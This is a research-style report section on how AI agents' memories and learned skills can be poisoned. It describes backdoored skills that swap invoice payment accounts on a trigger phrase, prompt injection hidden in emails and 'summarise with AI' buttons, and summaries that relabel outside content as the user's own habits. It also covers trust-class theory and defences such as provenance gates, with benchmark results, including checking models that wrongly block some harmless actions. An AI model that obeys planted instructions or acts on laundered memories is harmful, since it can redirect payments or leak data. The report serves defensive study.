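Trace2Skill, which analyses successes and failures separately before combining the lessons, was harder to poison, with the attack succeeding in 369 of 600 trials. The attacker's records for Trace2Skill described failed tasks, and each implied that a missing step had caused the failure. Leaving safety checks on is a poor explanation for an incorrect spreadsheet, and the instruction to switch them off got into the skill in 28 of 150 trials, compared with 146 of 150 on SkillClaw.

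SkillClaw has optional quality checks on incoming records and new skills, but Chen and colleagues left both off. Neither check examines who supplied the evidence. In a small pilot, the researchers added a rule that a pattern needs support from at least three users who don't appear to be copying each other. The rule stopped all 25 attempts from a single group of similar records, though an attacker with several accounts and more varied records might satisfy it.

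Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, studied an attacker with even less control, who can't write records and can only give the agent tasks. In their example, which is close to the supplier's case, an agent maintains a company's invoices. Whenever a request contains a certain phrase, the poisoned skill makes the requested edit and also replaces the payment account.

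The attacker sends requests that include examples of when to take the extra action and when not to, and asks the agent to state the rule before applying it. The agent's own record of the task then contains a clear statement of the rule, which the skill writer can copy. Repeating this across different tasks makes the rule look generally useful.

Across four models and two skill-writing systems, the agent completed the task and took the attacker's action in an average of 46% to 71% of requests that contained the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary tasks changed little. In one comparison on a system called SkillOpt, it was 44% with the poisoned skill and 47% with a clean one. SkillOpt tests each revision on a separate set of tasks before accepting it, but this did not keep the backdoor out.

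Both attacks are most dangerous when one skill draws on many people's work. If an agent learns only from its own user, an outsider must first take over that user's account or find another way to influence the records.

### Shared skills and instruction files

An attacker can also write a harmful skill and publish it where others download skills. Luo and colleagues review several such attacks, including SkillTrojan, which splits an encrypted payload among harmless-looking skills and reassembles it when a trigger appears, and BadSkill, which hides the backdoor in a small model that comes with the skill. A company can defend against these attacks by installing only skills it has reviewed, but that policy doesn't cover a skill that its own system wrote from poisoned records. Chen and colleagues point out that checking the origin of such a skill would correctly show that the company's system wrote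 it.

Standing instructions may be stored next to ordinary notes. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw and similar agents as keeping the user's profile, the agent's memory and its rules of behaviour as text files in one folder, which the agent may edit. Another file lists jobs to do on a schedule without a user present. If the agent can write to all of these, an email that gets it to save a note might also get it to change a rule or add a job. Giving the agent write access only to the notes would limit the damage, although a note such as "the user always wants this" can work much like a rule.

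Coding agents commonly read an instruction file from the software project they are working on, so anyone who gets a change to that file accepted can instruct every agent that opens the project. Such projects usually keep a history of who changed which line, but Dash and colleagues found no comparable, reliable record of where the entries in an agent's memory came from.

### Attempts by real companies

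Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments. The best evidence of attempts on the public is Microsoft's (2026) report on the marketing prompts mentioned earlier. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant entries in an assistant's memory. The companies were all real businesses, not criminal groups. They worked in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products.

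The prompts were typically behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website, one of which was advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

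In this case the text arrives through the user's own input box, so a system that labels information by where it arrived would label it as the user's. But the user only clicked an offer to summarise a page, so a resulting memory would be an unauthorised change.

Microsoft counted attempted rather than successful memory poisoning. It says some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred when it tested them. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical.

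Other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers, including the hidden email that changed ChatGPT's memories and the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues on live assistants. Dash and colleagues list Gemini and Amazon Bedrock among real-world incidents, but their sources for both are security researchers' accounts of their own attacks.

To find out how many of the marketing prompts worked, someone would have to compare the clicks with the memories that the same accounts saved afterwards. Security teams can use searches published by Microsoft to find messages with such links and the people who clicked on them, but these searches don't cover the assistants' memories. For now, users have to look through their saved memories themselves and delete any they don't recognise.

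## How sources are sorted into trust classes

A company has to decide what it is trusting each source to do before it sorts its sources into *trust classes*, which determine what each source's signals may influence.

### Three meanings of "trusted"

A source may be entitled to give instructions, reliable as evidence, or protected from tampering, and it can have one of these properties without the others. The finance manager is entitled to change a supplier's account number but may be wrong about the new one. An archive of incoming mail that nobody can edit will preserve a fraudster's email along with the rest. A bank statement is good evidence of what the company paid last month, but it is not a source the assistant should take instructions from. This matters because anyone who sends the company a small payment can usually add a reference line to the statement, and that line could contain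 an instruction.

| Source | May instruct the assistant | Good evidence of | Hard to tamper with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager's message | Yes, about payments | What the manager wants | If the account is secure |
| Bank statement | No | Past payments | Yes |
| Supplier's email | No | Little, until someone checks it | No |
| Locked mail archive | No | What arrived, and when | Yes |
| Assistant's own notes | No | What the assistant concluded | Only if outsiders can't cause a write |

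Software with a single "trusted" label can't represent these differences. If the company marks bank statements as trusted so that the assistant will rely on their figures, the reference lines become trusted too. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) objected to a similar use of the word in computer security, where a "trusted process" usually meant a program allowed to break the general rules. They thought it safer to specify exactly how each such program may affect the rest of the system.

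### Biba's integrity levels

Military computers in the 1970s already sorted information by secrecy. In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba worked out corresponding rules to prevent improper changes. His example was a database of transport routes, which almost everyone should be able to read and almost nobody should be able to change. One secrecy level can't express both requirements, so Biba gave every item an integrity level as well. Integrity here means only that a system keeps working as its creator intended, whether or not the intention was good.

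Let il(s) be the integrity level of a running program s, and il(o) the level of a file or other item o. Under Biba's strict policy,

$$s \text{ reads } o \Rightarrow il(s) \le il(o), \qquad s \text{ writes } o \Rightarrow il(o) \le il(s)$$

A program therefore can't read anything below its own level or write anything above it. If it reads one item and then writes another, the second can't have a higher level than the first. The same holds for any chain of programs and files, so summarizing an outsider's claim several times can't raise its level.

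Suppose outside mail has level 1 and payment records have level 3. The assistant must be at level 1 to read the supplier's email and at level 3 to change the payment record. No assistant can do both, so neither the fraudster's email nor an honest supplier's can lead to a change in the record.

Biba combined levels with compartments for subjects such as logistics or budget control, so items don't all have to fit into a single ranking. Information can't flow between items whose compartments don't match. A company could give each supplier its own compartment so that one supplier's messages could never affect another's records.

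Biba's *low-water-mark* policy lets a program read anything, but the program sinks to the level of what it reads:

$$il(s) \leftarrow \min\big(il(s),\, il(o)\big)$$

An assistant that starts the day at level 3 can open the supplier's email, but it then drops to level 1 and can no longer change payment records. A harmless newsletter would have the same effect. Biba called this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lock itself out of the files it needs, and only a restart restores its level. A restart doesn't change the level of saved notes, so if the assistant saved the supplier's claim in a level 1 note, it will drop to level 1 again when it reads the note.

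Another version lowers the level of files instead of programs. The assistant could still write the fraudster's number into the payment record, but the record would drop to level 1, which would at least make the problem visible. Biba thought this version unsuitable for controlling access because careless use would lower everything to the lowest level. Biba's report also describes a version that blocks nothing and only records the lowest-level information that could have affected each file.

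Biba's *ring* policy restricts writing but not reading. A level 3 assistant could read the email and change the record, so only its own judgement would protect the record. An agent that reads any web page and writes freely to its own memory is in roughly the same position. Even the strict policy protects information only if someone has assigned the levels properly, as MITRE acknowledges.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

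Businesses have to let outside information into their records, because orders, invoices and changes of address come from outside. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model based on how businesses handle this. It separates *constrained* data, such as payment records, from *unconstrained* data, such as incoming mail. Only certified procedures may change constrained data, and each user may run only particular procedures on particular data. A procedure that takes outside input must turn every possible input into a valid change or reject it, and must log enough to reconstruct what it did.

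For the supplier's email, a certified procedure could take the proposed account number, wait for an employee to call the supplier on the phone number already on file, log the employee's name and only then update the record. The assistant could fill in the form but couldn't write to the record. Clark and Wilson also require *separation of duties*, so whoever certifies a procedure can't run it. An employee who could remove the phone call from the procedure therefore couldn't use the weakened version to redirect a payment.

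A language model would be a poor choice for a certified procedure, because nobody can check what it will do with every possible email. A short piece of ordinary code is much easier to certify. But the code can check only that an employee has recorded a phone call, and an employee in a hurry may record a call without making it.

### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer defined a stricter goal. Let w be the full sequence of commands that everyone gives a system, and let p_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands of a group G. The group does not interfere with a user u if, for every possible w,

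$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u\big(p_G(w)\big)$$

where out_u is what the system shows to u. Security researchers often use this to protect secrets, by requiring that the actions of people with access to secrets have no effect on what anyone else sees. To study poisoning, we can let G be the outsiders and u the bank that receives the company's payment orders. If we delete all the outsiders' emails and run the month again, the bank should receive exactly the same orders.

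An assistant that changes the account number because of an outsider's email fails this test. So does one that holds the payment until someone has phoned the supplier, because the outsider has still affected when the bank gets the order. A change that the finance manager orders after reading the email passes, because deleting the outsiders' emails leaves the manager's command in the sequence. This matches the earlier account of unauthorised changes, which counts an update as authorised even if a fraudster deceived the manager into ordering it.

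A learning system can't meet this standard for its whole state and still learn from untrusted data. If x_T stands for the trusted signals and x_U for the untrusted ones, the update rule would have to satisfy

$$U(S, x_T, x_U) = U(S, x_T) \quad \text{for every } x_U$$

If untrusted signals cannot change a system, the system cannot learn from them. A spam filter, for example, could not learn from spam, and a language model could not learn from most of the web.

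The guarantee is more practical when it covers only part of a system. For example, outside mail could influence the assistant's summaries and meeting reminders but never the account numbers it pays. The company would still need a way to accept a supplier's genuine new number.

### Endorsement as a controlled exception

An *endorsement* is a recorded decision by an entitled party to raise the trust class of a specific item. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) gives the example of a program that may release information only after a certain time. The requester supplies the time, so it starts with low integrity. The program checks that the time is in the past, then raises the time's integrity and releases the information.

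In the supplier's case, the phone call is the check, and it should raise the trust class of that one account number only. The rest of the email and the sender's future messages should keep the class they had. Human approval is a form of endorsement, and any person or program that endorses an item needs a check that bears on the risk. For example, code can compare a time with a clock, but it can't determine who owns a bank account from the number alone.

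According to *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017), it is unsafe to endorse data if its author could write it but not read it. Suppose an outsider's email asks the assistant to copy the last line of a confidential contract into the payment reference. The sender can't read that line but has chosen where it goes. If an employee approves the payment without noticing the line, confidential text leaves the company in the payment reference.

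An endorsement that avoids this problem is called *transparent*. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) illustrates the condition with short programs. A program may copy an untrusted value into a trusted variable, but it may not do so only when a secret equals 1, because an untrusted party's influence must not depend on a secret it can't see. An assistant that copied the fraudster's account number into the payment record would therefore satisfy the condition, which doesn't require the copied value to be correct.

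### Authority orders for language models

AI developers now publish rankings of whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority. *Root* rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. Next are *system* rules, which only OpenAI can set, then instructions from *developers* who build products on the model, then instructions from *users*. Last are *guidelines*, which are defaults that even context can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but should not help a user make a bomb. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher level grants it.

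Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says Claude should trust Anthropic most, then the businesses that deploy Claude, then users, though the order is not strict. It also says Claude should treat instructions in emails, documents and search results as information, not as commands.

These rankings depend on the software around the model. In OpenAI's format, the application assigns each message a role, and the role determines the message's authority. Hermes, the agent that copies its saved memory into the system prompt, can therefore put a note based on a stranger's email among the operator's instructions, which gives the note authority it didn't have when the assistant wrote it.

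A model may also fail to follow the ranking. OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well 32 model configurations followed such a ranking. In some tests, the user asked for something the system prompt had ruled out. In others, the user gave an ordinary task, and a tool returned text, such as a product description or a support ticket, in which the researchers had put a conflicting instruction. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction.

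| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Without a conflicting instruction, the models succeeded 98.3% of the time on the tool tasks, so the low scores don't come from a general inability to do them. Grok's scores also show that a model can reject conflicting instructions from users and still follow those in text from a tool.

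On average, models resisted 77.7% of attempts to make them take an unauthorised action, such as closing someone else's support ticket, but only 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what a tool had returned. Misreporting is more worrying for memory, because a misreported fact can go straight into the assistant's notes. When the system prompt prohibited all tool use and the user asked for it anyway, models obeyed the ban only 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on a single tool. A company that wants an assistant never to write to memory would do better to remove the memory tool than to forbid its use.

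Warnings helped some models much more than others. A detailed warning about instructions in tool results raised the average score from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok's score rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen's stayed at about 5%. Opus scored perfectly across 1,824 scenarios, each run five times, but McCauley and colleagues built the instructions from templates. An attacker who keeps adjusting a text to one model may do better, as the trained email writer did against agents that had resisted every handwritten attack. The benchmark dates from July 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

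*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models responded more to claims of authority or expertise than to the official ranking of messages. Fraudsters exploit the same tendency in employees when they write in a chief executive's name.

Even perfect obedience to the ranking wouldn't stop an assistant from recording the wrong account number, because the supplier's email contains no instruction.

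### Trust classes for training data

Developers of language models often distinguish curated text, such as encyclopaedias and textbooks, from crawled web text. They can give curated text more influence by repeating it or saving it for the end of pretraining. But the weights don't record what the model learned from each source. If a developer applied Biba's low-water-mark rule for files to the weights, a single crawled page would reduce the whole model to the lowest class, along with everything the model wrote. The rule seems extreme, but it is a good reason not to trust a model's output more than its training data. Curated text isn't guaranteed to be safe from tampering either, since it includes Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit.

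A developer can try to preserve the distinction by putting a source tag, such as the website's name, at the start of each document. The model then learns to predict

$$p(x_t \mid \text{source}, x_{<t})$$

so it can associate different claims and styles with different sources. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and junk text. The junk greatly reduced how many biographical facts the models stored, but adding a domain name to the useful documents restored much of the loss. The researchers did not have to tell the models which domain was worth learning from.

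Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested more directly whether a model learns which sources are reliable in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They fine-tuned a model on statements that each carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag agreed with question-and-answer examples in the same training set, while statements with the other contradicted them. When the model later trained on new statements with both tags, it relied more on those with the tag previously attached to accurate statements, even though this training included no examples that confirmed or contradicted the new statements.

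This could help with obscure subjects, where little clean text contradicts a planted claim, because the model could discount the claim based on its source. But neither experiment included an attacker who tried to make a bad source look reliable. A website could publish accurate pages for years and then add one lie, which the model would be more likely to believe because of the site's record. Developers would also still need a separate rule for commands, because a tag that makes a model believe a source more doesn't authorize that source to instruct it.

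### Sources that don't fit their class

A stranger's comment on a reputable news site has the site's address but not its editors' approval. Biba pointed out that if a policy distinguishes parts of a file, a mechanism that controls only whole files can't enforce it. The same is true of web pages. Quality filters that judge whole pages, like those Graf and colleagues used, give the comment the same class as the article, and a source tag with the site's name would also give the comment the site's reputation. The developer could label comments separately while the page's structure is still intact, or give the whole page the class of its least trusted part. Few crawled pages have a comment section, so the second option would lower the class of only a small part of a crawl. It would miss any comment section that the developer's software failed to recognise.

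When a fraudster emails from a supplier's stolen account, the label is accurate because the email does come from the supplier's mailbox, so checking the sender's address doesn't expose the fraud. A thief who takes over the finance manager's account also gains the manager's entitlement to change payments. Narrow entitlements limit the damage, and requiring two people to approve a payment change makes the theft harder. If a thief had a 1% chance of taking over each of two accounts, and the chances were independent, the chance of getting both would be 0.01%. In practice it would probably be higher, because one convincing email can deceive two people in the same office.

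A tool may be entirely trustworthy and still return an outsider's text. An email reader that copies every message correctly is reliable about what the message contains, but that doesn't make the message true. Biba's low-water-mark rule suggests how to label the result:

$$il(\text{result}) = \min\big(il(\text{tool}),\, il(\text{text})\big)$$

This is stricter than OpenAI's current approach. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This exception is useful when, for example, a coding agent's program won't start and the error message gives the command to install a missing component. The user would normally want the agent to run that command. But an attacker can write text that looks like a routine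 error message, and the model has to read that text before it can decide whether the command fits the user's wishes.

Many fake sources can also agree with one another. Suppose each of five web pages is four times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. If the pages are independent, they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, so a claim that started with odds of 1 to 100 ends at about 10 to 1 in favour. If one person wrote all five, they multiply the odds by only 4, and the claim is still 25 to 1 against. Counting pages would therefore favour whoever can publish the most, such as the Pravda network.

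Under Biba's rules, a thousand level 1 pages that agree are still level 1. Raising their class because they agree would be an endorsement, which would require establishing that different people wrote them using different sources of information. That is difficult when a language model can give every page its own style. It is often easier to find one source the attacker couldn't have controlled, such as the phone number the company had on file before the email arrived.

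## Enforcing source labels on an agent's memory

A trust class protects an agent's memory only while it stays attached to the information. When an agent consolidates its memory, by summarising what it has read or merging its notes, it can make outside content look as if it came from a trusted source. This *provenance laundering* gives the content authority that nobody decided to grant.

### How a summary hides its source

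*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page that suggests resuming a workflow called PM-A011 when setting up monitors. An agent reads the page during one task and writes a note in its memory: "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". When the user asks for help with a monitor in a later task, the agent finds the note and resumes the workflow, because the note presents it as the user's habit.

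The original web page told an agent what to do, which a filter or a cautious model might have noticed. The note only describes how the user works and doesn't mention the page. A supplier's claim to have changed banks can similarly become "we pay this supplier at the following account". The attacker doesn't have to disguise the text, because the summarising model drops the suspicious wording when it writes the note.

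Xu and colleagues had several open models write such notes. In one set of cases, based on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks, notes by a 3-billion-parameter model led to the attacker's action only 8% of the time. But 99% of the notes presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something close to a confirmation. So even when the attack rate is low, an agent's memory can be full of notes that misstate where their content came from, and a different model might act on them.

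Filters worked poorly on these notes. In a synthetic test with a 14-billion-parameter note writer, the agent carried out 93% of the attacks, and a filter for typical prompt-injection phrases made no difference. A broader content filter cut the rate to 20% but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. When the attacks used more roundabout wording, the content filter made no difference either.

### Matching authority to risk

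Xu and colleagues' defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), stores each note's source separately from its text. The runtime records the source, and the model that writes the note can't change it. PPMF has six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user confirmed and system. A claim q in a memory m gets no more authority than its least trusted support:

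$$\text{auth}(q,m) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o_i) : o_i \in \text{supp}(q)\}$$

Here supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim. This rule is close to Biba's low-water-mark rule, but it applies to each claim instead of the whole note. If a note combines a supplier's name that the user typed with an account number from an email, only the number is limited to the email's level. Only a recorded event, such as the user confirming the number, can raise the number's level.

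Before the agent uses a tool, a gate compares the authority of the relevant memories with the risk of the action.

| Action | Lowest level that can authorise it |
|---|---|
| Searching or reading | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or going to an account page | User history |
| Sending, posting or deleting | User confirmed |
| Buying or paying | User confirmed |
| Changing a password or other secret | User confirmed |

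Ordinary code finds the relevant memories by matching the account, address or file in the tool call to the stored records. If several memories match, the gate uses the label of the least trusted one, so an unrelated confirmation can't make a fraudster's account number trusted. The agent can still mention that number in a summary of the day's mail, but it can't pay the account until the user confirms the number.

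With intact labels, PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests and allowed almost all the legitimate actions. Both results follow largely from how Xu and colleagues built the tests. Every legitimate high-risk action had a recorded confirmation, and no malicious case did. In the largest test, with 3,680 web pages, they paired each malicious page with an unconfirmed action and each harmless page with a confirmed one. A program that ignored the pages and only looked for a confirmation would also have scored perfectly. The tests show that the code follows the rule, but not how often an agent's ordinary work would lack a confirmation.

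Removing parts of the system was more informative. When the gate was removed but the notes still described their sources in words, attacks succeeded 97% of the time with one note writer and 100% with another. When the gate stayed but the notes no longer included their sources, the gate blocked every legitimate action in the synthetic tests.

PPMF also depends on accurate records. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, the gate treated those memories as untrusted. No attack succeeded, but only 81% of the confirmed actions went ahead. Wrong records were more dangerous than missing ones. About 9% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged, and about 11% succeeded when 10% of risky actions were marked as less risky. PPMF's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who tricks a user into giving a real confirmation.

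### How far a label should spread

Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, everything an agent writes after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted until a restart, even notes that owe nothing to the email. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, try to trace influence more finely. Their system records which earlier entries were in front of the model when it wrote a new one, and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1. It then computes the new entry's risk level t as

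$$t(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c) > \tau\,]\; t(p)$$

A memory entry takes the highest risk level among the parent entries whose influence on it, expressed as a weight, exceeds a threshold. Level 0 is trusted and level 3 is external. The weights can come from a second language model that judges how much each parent influenced the entry, or from measurements inside the agent's own model. A cruder option is to give every entry in the context window a weight of 1.

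MemLineage also checks each value in an action separately. Suppose an agent is about to make a payment and has both a trusted bill and a stranger's note in its context. The payment can go ahead if the account number comes from the bill. If the number comes from the note, the software can replace it with the one on the bill. In a test of 13 actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, this approach blocked every value the attacker supplied, and the agent still completed 9 of the actions. It completed none under a rule that distrusted the whole context. The improvement came from checking values separately and would not require weighted links.

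The weights are a weak point. If the judging model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each further rewriting reduces the weight by 30%, the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, that link no longer counts as strong, and by default MemLineage treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted. Repeated summarising would therefore make an untrusted claim trusted. Ouyang and Hou also defeated the default settings by leaving a parent unrecorded and by pushing its weight down to 0.20.

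A stricter mode, which counts weaker links and refuses sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parent, stopped all three attacks. But that refusal also blocked one of four legitimate test tasks, sending an email based on a reminder the user had saved. Each result comes from a single scripted check, so the results show where the mechanism can fail but not how often.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that authority shouldn't depend on anything an attacker can obscure by rewriting. In Louck's system, the runtime labels each item by the channel it arrived through, and everything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool if the agent gave it untrusted input. An untrusted value can lead to a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources supply the same value or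 the user authorises that specific action. The authorisation works once and names the tool, the value and the amount, so nobody can use it to pay a different account.

Louck tested eight models. Without a defence, the agents carried out 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundered ones. Louck's own version of lineage tracing stopped the direct attacks but let through 47% of the laundered ones, while the origin-based system stopped them all. It also allowed every legitimate action that had two trusted sources, but always required the user's confirmation for those that didn't. Such confirmations could be common in the supplier's case, since a supplier that changed banks yesterday may not have its new account number in any other record the company trusts.

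The two sources must be independent. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two. If both took their data from the same place, counting them as one source brought the rate back to zero. Requiring three sources instead of two also stopped an attacker who controlled two, but it took more confirmations.

### Hiding untrusted memories from the model

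In all three systems, the model that plans the agent's actions can still read untrusted notes. Louck acknowledges that such notes can bias the model's answers even if they can't trigger a payment. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the notes away from the planning model altogether.

PerMIT uses two models. A *protected* model plans and calls tools but receives only placeholders for outside material. A *quarantined* model can read and search that material but has no tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier whose new account number is in an untrusted note. The quarantined model finds the number, and the protected model puts its placeholder into the payment. Before the payment tool runs, a gate displays the actual number, its source and the user's original request. A person or another model then accepts or rejects the number. If the number is accepted, the runtime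 makes a trusted copy of it for that tool and leaves the original note untrusted.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email makes an agent send private information to an attacker in a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model operated the gate. This is weak evidence that the language model judged well, because even with a gate that accepted everything, all the attacks failed on two of the four main models and 90% failed on the other two. The quarantined model may have returned a clean value or refused, so not every attack gave the gate something harmful to reject.

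The language models at the gate also rejected some requests that came up in harmless tasks. Across seven agent models, they rejected 3% to 34% of these requests, depending on the agent and the model checking it. Kimi K2.5's average score on useful abilities fell the most, from 91% with perfect decisions to 71%. A small checking model that worked well with one agent could do badly with another, so a company would have to test its own combination of agent and checking model.

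Users can also share approvals through PerMIT. Once ten users have accepted the same entry, others can use it without checking it themselves. If someone objects, a panel of later users decides. If an honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry 60% of the time and two of the ten reviewers work for the attacker, the chance that the eight honest ones all miss it is 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. Including the panel route raises the bound on the attacker's chance of success to 0.9% per attempt. It would be higher still if reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all use the same model.

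In a test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries reached the shared memory. But the filter also reduced the benefit of sharing knowledge. On telephone support tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65% without shared knowledge, 80% with the 48 entries the community had approved, and 88% with all 71 entries agents had contributed.

### What the theorems prove

Ouyang and Hou prove, by a short induction on paper, that an untrusted label at the start of a chain reaches the end if every link has a weight above the threshold. The proof assumes the weights are above the threshold, and their own attacks broke the system where that assumption failed.

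Louck used TLA⁺, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to another, with a program that goes through every state the system can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. Within it, Louck reports three results:

- If the gate decides from a note's wording, or from a link inferred from the wording, an attack is possible. The checker found the sequence: an outsider's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
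- If the runtime doesn't label items by origin when it writes them, an attack is possible.
- If it does, and the gate follows Louck's rule, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains an unauthorised action.

The first result doesn't rule out every kind of lineage tracing. MemLineage's cruder option links a note to everything that was in the context window, whatever the note's wording. This option stopped all three types of attack in Ouyang and Hou's main test.

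To extend the third result to larger memories, Louck defined a condition that implies safety and used the checker to confirm that no single step can break it. The checker confirmed this only for the small model, and Louck argues by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. This is plausible because none of the steps depends on those numbers, but no computer has checked the argument.

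Jiang and colleagues proved their results in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so the results cover runs of any length. Under their first theorem, *Action Integrity*, every value that reaches a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user accepted for that tool.

The second theorem, *Reasoning Integrity*, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting point, the same typed input and the same random choices. The untrusted material may differ completely. If DT is everything the gate displays, together with the decisions made there, and B is everything the protected model does, then

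$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

This is a weaker form of Goguen and Meseguer's non-interference. Outsiders may influence the agent, but only through what the gate displays.

Neither theorem shows that an accepted value is correct. Both still hold if a finance manager believes the fraudster's email and accepts the new number. An acceptance also isn't limited to one purpose, so once the manager has accepted a number for the payment tool, the agent may reuse it to pay a different supplier without asking. Lean checked the system for a single user, but the results about shared memory have only been proved on paper.

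A proof that a policy is sound also doesn't guarantee that the software applies it everywhere. Trojan Hippo comes with a defence that is meant to block outgoing email once the agent has read anything from outside. Jiang and colleagues found that its email search tool reported the untrusted text to one part of the program but not to the part that checked outgoing messages. With the model GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory set-ups.

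### Labels shown and labels enforced

Source labels need enforcing only if models that can see them sometimes disregard them. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this with six current models in November 2026. Each model played a back-office assistant through 60 sessions, handling details of twenty invented companies, such as payout accounts and billing contacts. The user stated 20 of these details, and another 15 legitimate ones appeared only in outside documents. Each run also included 30 planted items, for a total of 150 per model over five runs. Some contradicted the user, some supplied a detail the user had never given, and some told the assistant to send copies of material to an outside address.

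Motwani compared an agent without labels, one whose model could see the labels, and one whose runtime enforced them. When the runtime enforced the labels, an untrusted memory could not start an action, and the user had to confirm any use of an untrusted value. The simulated user approved one in ten bad requests. The table gives the percentage of planted items that the agent saved when it had no defence, and the percentage that later caused a wrong action.

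| Model | Saved | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The undefended models differed mostly in whether they saved anything when they read the planted documents. Llama saved something from every one. The other five models saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded documents, such as those telling the assistant to ignore an earlier setting, and from 53% of the plainly worded ones. Once an item was in memory, the attack usually worked.

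In all 990 cases where a model could see both an entry labeled trusted and one labeled untrusted and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when the only available entry was untrusted and the request would have a real effect. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used the untrusted entry, while Luna used it in 10% of these cases, Terra in 68% and Llama in 99%. Paying a new supplier is one such case, because the user has never stated the supplier's account number.

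Under enforcement, attacks succeeded only when the simulated user approved them. When the user never approved a bad request, no attack succeeded on any model. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate rose to 15% for Llama and 4% for Terra, but stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, which never proposed the planted value.

For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, enforcement prevented almost no attacks beyond those the labels alone had prevented. But a company can't be sure in advance how a model will treat labels, and an update may change how it treats them. Enforcement also had the benefit of reducing the number of questions these three models asked.

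### One question for each outside fact

Motwani repeated the runs without planted items to measure how much enforcing the labels hindered the agent. The table shows the percentage of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
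| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

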